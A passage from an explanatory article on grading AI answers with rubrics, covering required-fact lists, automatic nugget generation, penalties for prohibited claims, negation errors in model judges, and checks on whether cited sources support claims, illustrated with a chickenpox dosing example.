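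Sources can also disagree about the fact itself, as they often do about the number of casualties in a disaster. Mayfield and colleagues let the assessor decide whether to merge such figures. Any of the figures could be acceptable in a general account of the disaster, but they may have to stay separate in a report on how news services covered it.

A criterion for a measured quantity needs a tolerance. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues give their judge the example of an engine with a displacement of 269 cubic inches. The judge should accept 268.5 or "around 270", give partial credit for "between 250 and 300", and treat 340 as a contradiction. The right margin depends on what the reader will do with the number. Rounding an engine's size by half a percent won't mislead readers, but a criterion for the child's dose might accept only "5 ml of the 250 mg/5 ml liquid" and "250 mg", which are the same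 amount.

When several facts would serve equally well, a criterion can require a minimum number of them. R4 requires at least two signs that call for urgent help, without listing which signs count. A closed version would read "names at least two of the following: breathlessness; dehydration; red, hot or painful skin around the blisters". Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues insist on closed lists and forbid "etc.", so that the judge can see every acceptable option. However, with a closed list, an answer gets no credit for a genuine warning sign that the criterion's author forgot to include.

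An open version would put the same signs after "such as" and let the judge accept others. This is fairer to unusual answers but relies more on the judge's medical knowledge. Both versions must make clear that an answer need not mention every sign listed. If R4 only listed the three signs, a strict judge could fail Answer A for not mentioning the skin. The criterion should also describe a fact rather than prescribe a phrase, because the judge must recognize "hardly peeing" in Answer A as a sign of dehydration.

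### A list of facts is an opinion

However carefully someone words the criteria, another expert would have chosen slightly different facts. Mayfield and colleagues therefore treat nuggets "as opinion, not fact". They borrow the idea from information retrieval, where people often disagree about which documents are relevant to a query. Treating relevance as the opinion of the person with the query lets researchers test a search engine without first settling every disagreement. They can use that person's judgments and then check whether someone else's would change the ranking of systems. In Voorhees's pilot, using someone else's judgments hardly changed the ranking.

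The person who writes the list should therefore also judge the answers, even if they arrive months later. A developer who uses a model as the judge can't do this, so the criteria must be complete enough to apply without asking the author what they meant.

A list of required facts can also miss good ones. Mayfield and colleagues recommend never deducting points for a sentence that matches no nugget but cites a source and reports it accurately, because someone else might have counted it as a nugget. Their scoring procedure leaves such sentences out of the score, and they suggest a length limit to stop systems from adding sentences in the hope of matching a nugget. The 2003 pilot was harsher because every unlisted fact used up some of the allowed length.

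Under the chickenpox rubric, adding that the child should drink plenty of water does not change an answer's score. This is fine for checking that an answer covers the essentials, but it is a weakness when several answers all meet R1 to R4 and the developer wants the best one, because the difference between them may lie in the unlisted facts. One remedy is to read answers from several systems before settling the list and look for facts that the author missed. NIST's assessors did this in the pilot, when they drew up their lists from all the responses.

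Mayfield and colleagues also want people, not models, to write the lists. If the same model writes the lists and answers the questions, the test may favor answers like that model's.

### AutoNuggetizer

Writing lists by hand is slow. For TREC in 2024, NIST's assessors needed about 2.5 hours per question, according to Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*. The paper presents AutoNuggetizer, a program that hands the whole job to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It grades systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes an answer from documents that a search engine has found. The program works in five steps:

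1. It collects passages that are at least related to the question. A separate model-based tool called UMBRELA grades their relevance, though human assessors can do this instead.
2. GPT-4o reads the passages and builds up a list of nuggets, starting from an empty one and revising it as it goes. The prompt asks for at most 30 nuggets of 1 to 12 words each, without redundancy and in decreasing order of importance.
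3. GPT-4o labels each nugget vital or okay. The program sorts the nuggets by importance and keeps the first 20.
4. GPT-4o compares an answer with up to ten nuggets at a time and decides whether the answer conveys each one fully, partly or not at all. The program's names for these verdicts are "support", "partial support" and "not support", but they concern only the content of the answer, not whether a source backs it.
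5. The program calculates two scores, and a nugget that the answer conveys only partly counts as zero in both:

all-strict score = fully conveyed nuggets ÷ all nuggets

vital-strict score = fully conveyed vital nuggets ÷ all vital nuggets

A system's score is its average over all questions, and the vital-strict score is the main measure.

Pradeep and colleagues illustrate this with the query "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade", which GPT-4o also answered. These are five of the nuggets and the verdicts on that answer:

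| Nugget | Label | Conveyed? |
|---|---|---|
| African rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | vital | fully |
| African rulers waged wars to capture more slaves | vital | no |
| African rulers exchanged slaves for firearms | vital | partly |
| African rulers' involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | vital | fully |
| African rulers' trade led to increased internal slavery | okay | partly |

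On these five nuggets, the all-strict score is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.40, and the vital-strict score is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.50.

The verdict on firearms looks wrong. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same project, prints the full answer. The answer lists guns among the goods the rulers received and adds that they exchanged captives for European goods, often luxury items or weapons. A careful reader would say that this fully conveys the nugget, which would raise the vital-strict score to 0.75.

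Some of the 15 nuggets printed in the earlier report have the faults described above. The first combines capturing slaves with selling them. "African rulers waged wars to capture more slaves" and "African rulers captured slaves from raids and wars" are nearly the same fact, although the prompt forbids redundancy. Both are vital, so an answer that leaves out warfare loses credit twice.

A NIST assessor edited a draft list for this question and then judged the same answer by hand. The main nugget in the edited list, labelled vital, was only that African rulers sold slaves to European traders, and the answer conveys it. Pradeep and colleagues show four other nuggets from that list, all labelled okay, none of which the answer conveyed. On those five nuggets, the answer's vital-strict score is 1.00 and its all-strict score is 0.20. The complete lists might give closer results, but the example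 shows how much one answer's grade depends on who chose the facts.

### How well the automatic scores agreed with people

TREC provided a large test of the method. Systems answered 301 questions from the logs of the search engine Bing, such as "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", in up to 400 words each. NIST's assessors judged 45 runs (a run is one system's complete set of answers) on 56 of these questions. They wrote the list of required facts themselves for 20 questions, and for the other 36 they spent about an hour per question editing a draft by GPT-4o. The assessor responsible for a list then compared every answer with it, without seeing the model's verdicts.

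The fully automatic scores ranked the runs much as the assessors did. On the vital-strict score, Kendall's tau was 0.887 for the questions with edited lists and 0.727 for those with manual lists. Ignoring ties, the two methods put about 94% and 86% of pairs of runs in the same order, respectively.

Some of the difference arises because fewer questions had manual lists. When Pradeep and colleagues used only 20 of the questions with edited lists, tau fell to 0.826. The rest may arise because assessors who edit a draft start from the model's choice of facts. Dietz, in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, warns that people who begin with a model's suggestions may rubber-stamp them. Assessors spent an hour on each draft, so they probably did more than that, but the draft may still have influenced them in subtler ways.

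Agreement on individual questions was much lower. When Pradeep and colleagues ranked the runs separately for each question, the average tau was between 0.36 and 0.54, depending on the type of list and the score. For vital-strict scores with edited lists, tau was 0.49, so the two methods ordered roughly three in four pairs of runs the same way.

The result improved when people supplied the list and GPT-4o did only the matching. With the edited lists, the average tau for single questions rose from 0.49 to 0.66, which corresponds to agreement on about five pairs in six. Writing the lists also takes people less work than matching, because they write a list once per question but would have to match it against every answer from every system. Dietz's annotation tool divides the work the same way.

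However, GPT-4o often disagreed with the assessors about whether an answer conveyed a nugget. With the edited lists, the assessors judged that answers fully conveyed 35.6% of the nuggets, and GPT-4o gave the same verdict on only two-thirds of these. It rated 18.7% of nuggets as partly conveyed, compared with the assessors' 6.6%. Partial matches score zero, so this lowered the scores, which matters less for a ranking than for interpreting a single result.

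GPT-4o is now well behind the best models, so a current judge would probably match nuggets more accurately. It is less clear how much better it would be at choosing them, since two people would also choose differently. The study doesn't show how much people's choices would differ, because only one assessor judged each question.

Pradeep and colleagues conclude that their method can replace human assessment for comparing systems, but that it is "inadequate for fine-grained debugging of individual answers". Comparing systems also needs some caution, because a few very weak systems are easy to place at the bottom and raise tau for the whole ranking. Li and colleagues cite a reanalysis by Clarke and Dietz of another comparison between manual and automatic assessment, in which tau was 0.89 for all 75 systems but 0.51 for the top 20. The lower figure is more relevant to a developer choosing between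 two good systems.

*DoGMaTiQ*'s correlations were more stable, staying nearly the same when Li and colleagues left out lower-priority systems. Its rankings had a tau of 0.734 with those from human-written nuggets, but only 0.505 with those for which people both wrote and matched the nuggets. Automatic lists have therefore not yet replaced human ones, even for ranking.

### Facts that do not form a flat list

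The lists so far consist of separate facts that each earn credit independently, but some requirements don't fit this form. A question about which dishes use a certain ingredient has many good answers, and no particular dish is required. An account of how an object reached its modern form can name every stage correctly and still be wrong because the stages are out of order.

Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues handle such cases by writing each rubric twice. The author first writes a *meta-rubric*, which records how the facts belong together. Fixed rules then turn it into a flat list of checks for the judge. Their argument is that authors need structure to describe a good answer properly, whereas judges are more consistent when they decide one small point at a time. A meta-rubric has five types of item:

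| Type | Example | Resulting checks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple knowledge | The name of a dish | One |
| Strict list | The dish's core ingredients | One per ingredient |
| Flexible list | Dishes that use an ingredient | "At least N of the following", plus credit for naming more |
| Process | How an object reached its modern form | One per step, plus one or two for the order |
| Relationship | Why a lead-based glaze runs during firing | One for the related thing, plus one per aspect of the connection |

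Each item also has one of three levels of importance: answer-critical, valuable or context. These levels extend the old division into vital and okay, and checks that earn extra credit drop one level. For an answer-critical list of seven dishes, the rules produce one answer-critical check, "mention at least 2 of the following", and seven valuable checks, one for each dish. An answer with two dishes passes the main check, and further dishes from the list add a little to the score. Dishes that aren't on the list don't affect it. For lists of more than seven items, higher thresholds replace the single-item checks, because a dozen minor checks would take up too much of the rubric.

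In the chickenpox rubric, R4 is a flexible list that gives no further credit after an answer reaches the first threshold. To reward a third or fourth warning sign, an author could add separate checks with small weights.

The order check passes if the steps an answer includes are in the right sequence, even if other steps are missing. Separate checks cover missing steps, so this avoids penalizing an omission twice. Read literally, though, the rule also gives credit for correct order to an answer that mentions only one step.

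A list or process can also have what the paper calls a meta-insight, a pattern that no single item expresses. For example, if cooks make a dish with many kinds of red meat, the meats form a flexible list, and the meta-insight is that the dish nearly always contains some red meat. An answer could name three of the meats without stating that pattern.

The paper applies the method in GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, researched each question on the web and drafted the rubric, which trained annotators then revised. The average rubric has about 15 checks. Flexible lists occur in 86% of the rubrics, strict lists in 49%, processes in 17% and relationships in 6%. Only 2% consist entirely of simple facts. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues infer that a flat list of individually required facts would misrepresent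 98% of the questions. They base this on how they classified the facts, and did not grade the same answers with flat rubrics to see how much the scores would change.

Of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 58.7%, on a scale that penalizes contradictions more than omissions. Its answers fully met 55.2% of the checks, partly met 11.5%, missed 29.2% and contradicted 4.1%. The weakest model, Llama 3.2 11B, missed 68.3% and contradicted 8.3%. The models failed much more often by leaving things out than by getting them wrong, so a grader who only looked for false statements would have overlooked most of these failures.

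Some of the omissions were due to the photographs. When the researchers named the object in the question instead of showing it, every model scored higher, most by 10 to 20 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 73.7%, still about a quarter short of the maximum.

Three models served as judges to test whether the ranking depended on the choice of judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked all 14 models identically, and their scores for each model were within 1.8 points of each other. Qwen3-VL 235B gave scores 4 to 11 points higher but changed the order only between neighboring models. This is strong evidence that judges can apply such checks consistently, but it compares model judges only with each other. It also can't reveal bias in the rubrics, because all three judges used the same list of facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the rubrics, and the two highest scores belong to Gemini models,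 though the annotators may have removed any advantage this gave them.

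## Prohibited claims: naming errors in advance and catching those nobody named

A list of required facts gives the same score to an answer that omits a fact and to one that contradicts it. On the R and E criteria alone, Answer B earns 24 of the 32 chickenpox points because it misses only R2. Answer B recommends aspirin, which could kill the child, but deleting that recommendation would not change the score because the answer would still lack the warning R2 requires.

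*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) found the same gap in longer documents. The study had language models write planning briefs for ten invented military crises and graded the briefs on 1,257 items written by experts. Some items named particular wrong moves, and the briefs made more than a quarter of them, about four per brief. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest, although it ranked only fifth on covering the required points. Failures on the required items gave little sign of such errors. A keyword search of the judge's explanations attributed 60.2% of those failures to omission and only 1.6% to incorrect or unsupported content, with 28% unclassified.

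### What to prohibit, and where to find it

Penalties are common in large rubric collections. *ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns web documents into questions and rubrics for training models. About 26% of its 1.1 million criteria are negative, close to the share in HealthBench.

Some prohibited claims are specific falsehoods, like the claim in P2 that antibiotics cure chickenpox. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark of Chinese legal questions, includes an exam question about a man who refuses to return the contents of a parcel delivered to him by mistake. An answer that calls his refusal fraud loses 5 points.

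Unsafe advice doesn't have to contain a false statement. "Give her aspirin" is an instruction, and the harm comes from following it. In a similar case from LexRubric, an admirer sends someone money and later sues to recover it as a loan. An answer loses 6 points if it advises the defendant to admit that the loan existed in exchange for easier repayment terms.

An overconfident claim may turn out to be true, but it is still an error because it expresses too much certainty, as in "she will be completely well by Friday". One of the wrong moves in MA-Bench is to treat a moderately confident judgment about who was responsible for something as confirmed fact.

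Irrelevant content deserves a penalty when it shows that the model misunderstood the question. *MedHallu* (2025), a benchmark for detecting false medical answers, counts such off-topic answers as a type of hallucination. Advice to drink plenty of water is harmless, but a paragraph on antiviral tablets for pregnant women suggests that the model misidentified the patient.

Known dangers and common misconceptions are the easiest to list, because official guidance already warns against them. P1 and P2 both came from such guidance. Other errors are found only by reading real answers. A list built from those answers covers the mistakes of the models that wrote them, but may miss mistakes the next model makes.

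*Rubricon* (2026) searches for gaps in a rubric by generating a weak answer that satisfies the current version. A reviewer who has not seen the rubric lists what is wrong with the answer, and a model turns the valid objections into new criteria. The model drops any objection that would matter only to someone following that particular answer, because the criteria must also be fair to answers that take another approach.

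Law examiners disagree about whether to name grave errors in advance, according to Nagl. If the errors are left to graders, they can penalize one that nobody foresaw, but the size of the penalty then depends on who is grading. Nagl favors naming grave errors in advance because a deduction is itself a grading decision.

### When an answer asserts a claim

P1 penalizes an answer that recommends aspirin, so the judge has to tell a recommendation from other uses of the word. An answer *asserts* a claim if a reader who trusted the whole answer would come to believe it or act on it. An answer only *mentions* a claim if it contains the words without endorsing them. Six sentences about aspirin show the difference:

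| Form | Wording | Recommends aspirin (P1)? | Warns against it (R2)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | "Never give her aspirin." | no | yes |
| Quotation | "Her grandmother may say 'give her an aspirin', but that is unsafe for children." | no | yes |
| Hedge | "A little aspirin is probably fine." | yes | no |
| Conditional | "If you run out of paracetamol, give her aspirin." | yes | no |
| Implication | "Any painkiller except ibuprofen will do." | yes | no |
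| Self-correction | "Give her aspirin. Sorry, that was wrong. Aspirin is dangerous for her." | no | yes |

The quotation is harmless only because the answer rejects it. "Many parents give aspirin", with nothing after it, reads like permission.

A hedge weakens a claim, but a parent can still act on "probably fine". By contrast, "I don't know whether aspirin is safe, so ask a pharmacist" neither recommends the drug nor warns against it. If a recommendation is conditional, the judge has to ask whether the condition could apply to this reader. Running out of paracetamol, for example, does happen to parents. "If a specialist has put her on daily aspirin, ring them today" is also conditional, but it doesn't recommend giving the drug.

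Implications are the hardest to judge. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) cites a benchmark on which models preferred the familiar implied reading of a text even where the context called for the literal one. Explicit instructions to read literally changed the result. Whoever writes a prohibited claim should therefore say which reading counts, for example by writing "recommends aspirin, by name or by implication".

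General instructions to be strict can make a judge lenient on prohibited claims. LexRubric tells its judge to mark a criterion as not satisfied if the match needs several steps of inference. This makes it harder for an answer to get credit for a required fact, but also harder to penalize it for a prohibited claim, because "not satisfied" means no penalty. Criteria with several parts have the same problem. Under HealthBench's instructions, an answer meets a criterion only if it meets every part, so an answer that recommended aspirin without a dose would escape a penalty for "recommends aspirin and gives a dose". To penalize either error, an author can join them with "or" or write two criteria.

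A prohibited claim doesn't count if the answer later plainly withdraws it. If an answer recommends aspirin in its first paragraph and forbids it in the last without saying which is right, a parent could follow either, so the answer should count as recommending aspirin. For a danger this serious, a rubric author might penalize even a withdrawn recommendation, because some readers stop before they reach the correction.

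No keyword ban can make these distinctions. A ban on "aspirin" would reject the reference answer, Answer A and Answer B, and pass only Answer C, which never mentions the drug. It would also reject the three harmless sentences in the table and pass the dangerous one about "any painkiller". A narrower ban on "give aspirin" would catch Answer B, but also the reference answer, which contains "should not give aspirin". The narrower ban would miss "give her aspirin", and both bans would miss the brand name Disprin.

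### One question with three possible answers

R2 and P1 together amount to a single question about what the answer does with aspirin:

| The answer… | R2 | P1 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| warns against it | met | no | +8 |
| is silent | not met | no | 0 |
| recommends it | not met | yes | −10 |

A developer can ask the judge this question directly and have a program convert "warns", "silent" or "recommends" into points. The judge then returns one verdict instead of two, so it can't contradict itself by finding that Answer B both recommends aspirin and warns against it. An answer that does both still needs a rule, and the safest rule is to treat it as a recommendation.

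Using both R2 and P1 makes sense if the author wants an answer that recommends aspirin to score lower than one that doesn't mention it. An answer that recommends aspirin then scores 18 points lower than one that warns against it, and the author should set the weights with that gap in mind. If the author intended a gap of only 10 points, the weights are wrong, because every answer that triggers P1 also loses the points for R2.

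A rewarded criterion and a penalized one count the same error twice if every answer must meet exactly one of them. Suppose a rubric gave 5 points for "names two warning signs" and took away 5 for "fails to name two warning signs". The second criterion would only double the weight of the first.

Chen, Li and colleagues forbid assessing the same legal point more than once, but they also pair a reward with a penalty on the same point. In the parcel case, an answer earns 7 points for disagreeing that the man committed fraud and loses 5 for calling his refusal fraud. An answer that avoids a conclusion neither gains nor loses points. But the question asks students whether they agree, so few answers are likely to avoid one, and the two criteria act much like one criterion worth 12 points.

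P2 has no matching required fact because the parent didn't ask about antibiotics. An answer scores 0 whether it correctly says antibiotics won't help or never mentions them.

### When "met" means the answer is bad

For most criteria, "met" means the answer did something right, but for P1 it means the answer recommends a dangerous drug. This reversal is the polarity problem. A judge who starts treating "met" as a mark of approval will mark P1 "met" for a safe answer, and that answer loses 10 points.

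Under HealthBench's instructions, the judge must report whether an answer meets an undesirable criterion, "not whether the response is good or not". In the example given, an answer correctly says that smoking is bad for you, and the criterion is "fails to give the user ...". The right verdict is "false", because the answer does not meet the criterion. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reprints the instructions in full.

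LexRubric's instructions follow the same pattern and add a longer explanation. They tell the judge to "focus only on whether the response triggers the negative behavior or defect" and to ignore any part of a negative criterion that describes what a good answer would have done. If P1 read "recommends aspirin when it should recommend paracetamol", for example, a careless judge might find paracetamol in Answer B and excuse the error. The instructions end by stating whether the criterion being judged is negative. Neither paper compares verdicts with and without these explanations, so their effect is unknown.

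MA-Bench shows how confusing it can be to score negative items. Its judge lists only the items that a brief fails, and every unlisted item counts as passed. For a negative item, "passed" means the brief contains the wrong move, so if the judge overlooks the item, the brief is penalized for a mistake it may not contain. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also had to correct the polarity of thirteen negative items after their experts graded a sample, which suggests that people who write rubrics get this wrong too.

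Phrases such as "fails to" and "does not" add another reversal. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) instructs the model that rewrites its penalties to ignore the phrasing and consider only which answers should trigger the penalty. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) avoids the word "met". Its judge labels each pitfall "PRESENT" or "NOT_PRESENT", and a program gives credit for each one that is absent.

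Another option is to turn the prohibition into a positive criterion, such as "does not recommend aspirin", worth 10 points, so that "met" is always good. But answers then earn points for leaving the claim out, and an empty answer would score 14 out of 46, or 30%, if the author rewrote both P1 and P2 this way. The criterion also contains a negation, which some judges handle badly.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, measured how often models change their verdict when a criterion is reworded as a negative. They wrote 12 criteria for emotional-support conversations, each in an affirmative and a negated form with the same meaning, and had six low-cost models apply them to conversations in Korean. The models' verdicts differed between the two forms in 12.1% of cases with English criteria and 14.1% with Korean ones. At least one verdict in each conflicting pair must be wrong,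 so at least 6% of all verdicts were errors with English criteria and at least 7% with Korean ones.

One criterion was that the counselor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified that the counselor had summarized but still marked the criterion as violated. This double negative is harder to evaluate than "does not recommend aspirin", and better models handled it well. On a set of constructed cases, Claude Opus 5.5 never changed its verdict with English criteria and changed it in 3.5% of cases with Korean criteria.

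An older experiment gave much worse results. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria and checked whether the judge, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict. It did so for only 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% from another. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been right, because an answer that never mentions aspirin fails both "says aspirin is safe" and "says aspirin is unsafe". This explanation doesn't apply to their other test, which kept the criterion the same and compared an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it. The judge told them apart as expected in 37.7% of pairs.

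Larger and newer models also make mistakes with negation, at least when they answer questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added words such as "not" to questions that models had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer about 40% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52% of the time. These are odd questions, and answering them is a different task from judging a finished answer.

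These experiments support describing the bad behavior affirmatively, as P1 does. In Han and Kim's constructed cases with English criteria, the average kappa between models from different companies was 0.89 for affirmative criteria and 0.78 for negated ones. None of the experiments measures how often a strong current judge gets a plainly worded prohibition wrong.

### Errors that are not on the list

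Suppose the chickenpox reference answer ended with "She can go back to school tomorrow." Chickenpox stays contagious until the blisters have scabbed over, so this advice would expose her classmates. The answer would still earn all 32 points, because no criterion mentions school.

*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested whether medical rubrics could separate original answers from versions containing hallucinations. On HealthBench, adding criteria improved the separation at first, but the gain then leveled off. A new criterion helps only if it concerns something the hallucinated version gets wrong.

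Gaps in rubrics also seem common. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) had five models look for faults in the rubrics of HealthBench Professional, and a majority of the models found a missing criterion in 89.1% of conversations. The models agreed poorly on which existing criteria were faulty, with kappas of 0.08 to 0.30 depending on the fault, so the 89.1% figure is rough.

An author could add a catch-all such as "contains false medical information". This covers the advice about school, but the judge then has to know the relevant medicine and assess the whole answer in one verdict. Checking each claim separately makes the judge's work more explicit.

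### Checking every claim

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) traces how this approach developed. FActScore, from 2023, splits an answer into *atomic facts*, each with a single piece of information, and checks them against a reliable source. The score is the share that the source supports:

score = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

SAFE, from 2024, extended this beyond biographies. A model splits the answer into claims, rewrites vague references such as "it" so that each claim makes sense alone, and drops claims that are irrelevant to the question. It then runs web searches for each remaining claim and decides whether the results support it. Critics found that the relevance step also removed many claims that were worth checking. VeriScore, also from 2024, instead extracts only verifiable claims and reads neighboring sentences for context, so it needs no rewriting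 step.

*Embedding Trust* (2025) criticizes most of these methods for needing several model calls per answer and becoming expensive as answers get longer. *ElementCheck* (2026), itself a newer method of this kind, describes two later versions that try to cut the cost. VeriFastScore trains a model with 8 billion parameters to extract and verify all the claims in roughly one pass, once it has the evidence. It runs much faster than VeriScore, and the two methods' scores correlate strongly. FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips the search when the model is already confident about a claim. Skipping the search saves money, but a claim the model is confidently wrong about would get through.

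Claim-by-claim checking would probably catch the advice about school, but its score barely reflects how dangerous an error is. Answer B makes about five claims, and four are correct, so it scores 0.80. Answer C makes two correct claims and scores 1.00 despite leaving out most of the advice. Splitting an answer into claims can also change what they mean. "Avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor advises it" becomes wrong if the program keeps only the second half. A program that extracts only verifiable facts might also discard the most important sentence, "you should give aspirin", because it is advice.

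### Counting contradictions with physicians' statements

*K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024) checks in the opposite direction. It starts from physician-approved statements and checks whether the answer *entails* (conveys) each one, *contradicts* it or is *neutral*. Each statement is therefore a three-state question like the one about aspirin.

Physicians at the health company K Health answered 201 questions from real patients. A second group, helped by GPT-4, split the answers into 1,589 statements and marked 892 of them as essential. Two measures follow:

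comprehensiveness = essential statements the answer entails ÷ all essential statements

hallucination rate = number of statements, essential or not, that the answer contradicts

One patient asked about taking Buspar and Zoloft, drugs for anxiety and depression. The physicians stated that the combination may increase the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction. A model's answer was that there were no known major interactions. Manes and colleagues suspect that public sources didn't mention the risk and that the model treated the lack of a warning as evidence of safety.

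An empty answer contradicts nothing and gets a perfect hallucination rate, so that rate has to be read alongside comprehensiveness. With three sample answers in its prompt, GPT-4 had the highest comprehensiveness, 67.7%, but made about 25 contradictions per 100 answers. GPT-3.5 with sample answers and retrieved medical pages made fewer, about 15 per 100, with a comprehensiveness of 62.9%. It declined to answer 4% of the questions, but excluding those questions raised its rate only to 16 contradictions per 100 answers.

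Three physicians classified 402 statements to test the automatic labels. Pairs of physicians agreed on 83.2% of them, and GPT-4 agreed with the physician majority on 83.0%. This agreement is weak evidence that GPT-4 catches contradictions. Even the worst model contradicted only about 7% of the statements, so a judge could miss many contradictions and still agree with physicians most of the time.

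The statements cost about $29,500 in physicians' time, or nearly $150 per question. After that, each new answer needs only a model's verdict on about eight statements and no web search. The price of this convenience is that the method can find an error only if it contradicts something the physicians wrote. If R1 to R4 were the physicians' statements, the methods would compare as follows:

| Answer | P1 and P2 | Claims supported | Statements contradicted |
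|---|---|---|---|
| Answer B | P1 triggered | 4 of 5 | 1 |
| Answer C | none triggered | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| Reference plus "Antibiotics will cure it" | P2 triggered | 5 of 6 | 0 |
| Reference plus "She can go back to school tomorrow" | none triggered | 5 of 6 | 0 |
| Empty answer | none triggered | no claims | 0 |

Only the claim-by-claim check finds the advice about school, but unlike the other methods, it takes more work with each additional sentence. A developer who can't run it on every answer can run it on a sample. If the same error turns up more than once, the developer can add it to the rubric as P3, which requires one more verdict per answer.

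## Evidence requirements: when a claim needs a source and whether the source supports it

Answer A gives the right dose of paracetamol but gets no credit for it, because E1 requires a cited page. Without one, a parent can't tell from the answer whether 5 ml is correct. A claim-by-claim checker such as SAFE would search the web for evidence, but under an evidence requirement the answer has to supply it, so a reader can check the claim too.

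### Six questions in one criterion

E1 is one line in the rubric, but a judge may have to settle six questions to apply it:

| Question | How it applies to E1 |
|---|---|
| Does the sentence need a source? | Only the dosing statement does. "Paracetamol is suitable" does not. |
| Does the answer give one? | Answers B and C name an NHS page. Answer A names nothing. |
| Does the source exist? | The NHS page does. An invented "NHS Chickenpox Dosing Guide" would fail. |
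| Does it support the whole claim? | The page gives the amount, the strength, the interval and the daily limit. |
| Is it good enough for the purpose? | A health authority's page is. A parenting forum is not, even if it gives the same dose. |
| Can the fact earn credit without it? | No. |

Researchers differ on which sentences need a source. Mayfield and colleagues exempt introductions, background that restates the request, and summaries of sentences that already have citations. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, expect a citation on almost every sentence, apart from pleasantries such as "I'm happy to help". E1 covers only the dose because that is the number a parent has to get exactly right.

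Sometimes a claim and its citation are in separate, nearby sentences. *AstaBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that do scientific research, tells its judge to assume that consecutive sentences can share citations. Walden, Mason and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-ARGUE*, assume that a citation covers only the sentence that carries it. An answer that gave the dose and then added, "This comes from the NHS page on paracetamol for children," would meet E1 under the AstaBench rule but fail it under the Auto-ARGUE rule, so the criterion should specify which rule applies.

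Some cited sources don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a New York attorney who faced sanctions in 2023 over a brief containing case citations made up by ChatGPT. In the paper's own tests, which covered web addresses, deep research agents had the highest hallucination rates, even though they gave far more citations than ordinary models with web search. These agents search the web and write long reports. A dead link alone doesn't prove that the source was invented, because the page may have moved or may block automated visitors. A judge without web access can't check either possibility, so whoever runs the judge should supply the cited page.

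Partial support is harder to handle. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) had human judges choose between full, partial and no support, and copy the sentences that justified a verdict of full or partial support. *InsightRAG* (2026) has a model judge use a similar scale and identify the strongest passage and its page. The rate it reports as "supported" includes partial support, which other studies count as failure, so two published rates can differ even if the citations are equally good.

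A claim can also overstate its source. Suppose an answer says "Give 5 ml every four hours" and cites the NHS page. The page allows only four doses a day, but a parent who followed the answer day and night would give six. In *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026), the judge labels such a claim a "force gap", meaning it is related to the cited passage but says more than the passage justifies.

A judge who saw only the page's title would miss the error. The AstaBench instructions still let a judge accept a reference based on its title if no quotation is available and the title suggests the paper is relevant, but the InsightRAG instructions forbid this.

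Whether a source is good enough depends on what the reader needs it for. For legal citations, *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) has the judge check whether the cited document addresses the specific legal issue, and treats ambiguous or indirect references as a sign that it doesn't. An NHS page on paracetamol for adults would fail a similar test for E1. A source's age can matter too. The British government's 2011 notice satisfies E1, so an author worried about outdated advice should write "current" into the criterion.

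Finally, the author has to decide whether to give credit for a fact without its source. Under E1, a correct dose and a wrong dose both score 0 if the answer cites nothing. Separate criteria for the dose and the source would give these answers different scores. A single joint criterion makes more sense if the fact is useless to the reader without a source, as it might be to a journalist who has to show an editor where a figure came from.

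### Support and truth

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a formal definition of support in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They call a statement *attributable to identified sources* (AIS) if the system names a source and a typical reader would agree with the sentence "According to this source, [statement]."

The statement has to make sense on its own before anyone can apply the test. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, and then how old he was when it came out. The system replies, "he was 25 years old". The judge first expands this to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" and then compares that with the source. Similarly, a judge needs to have seen the parent's question to know that "for her age" in Answer B means seven.

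The test does not establish that the source is right. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of sources to other measures, and Mayfield and colleagues likewise assume that the documents in their collection are truthful. Support and truth can therefore occur in any combination:

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| The source supports it | "5 ml of the 250 mg/5 ml liquid", citing the NHS page | "Aspirin is safe for her", citing a forum post that says so |
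| The source does not support it | The same dose, citing a page about head lice | "10 ml of the 250 mg/5 ml liquid", citing the NHS page |

E1 requires the source to support the claim and restricts the kind of source, which rules out both the forum post and the page about head lice. A judge who checked only for support would accept the forum post, while one who checked only whether the claim was true would accept the page about head lice.

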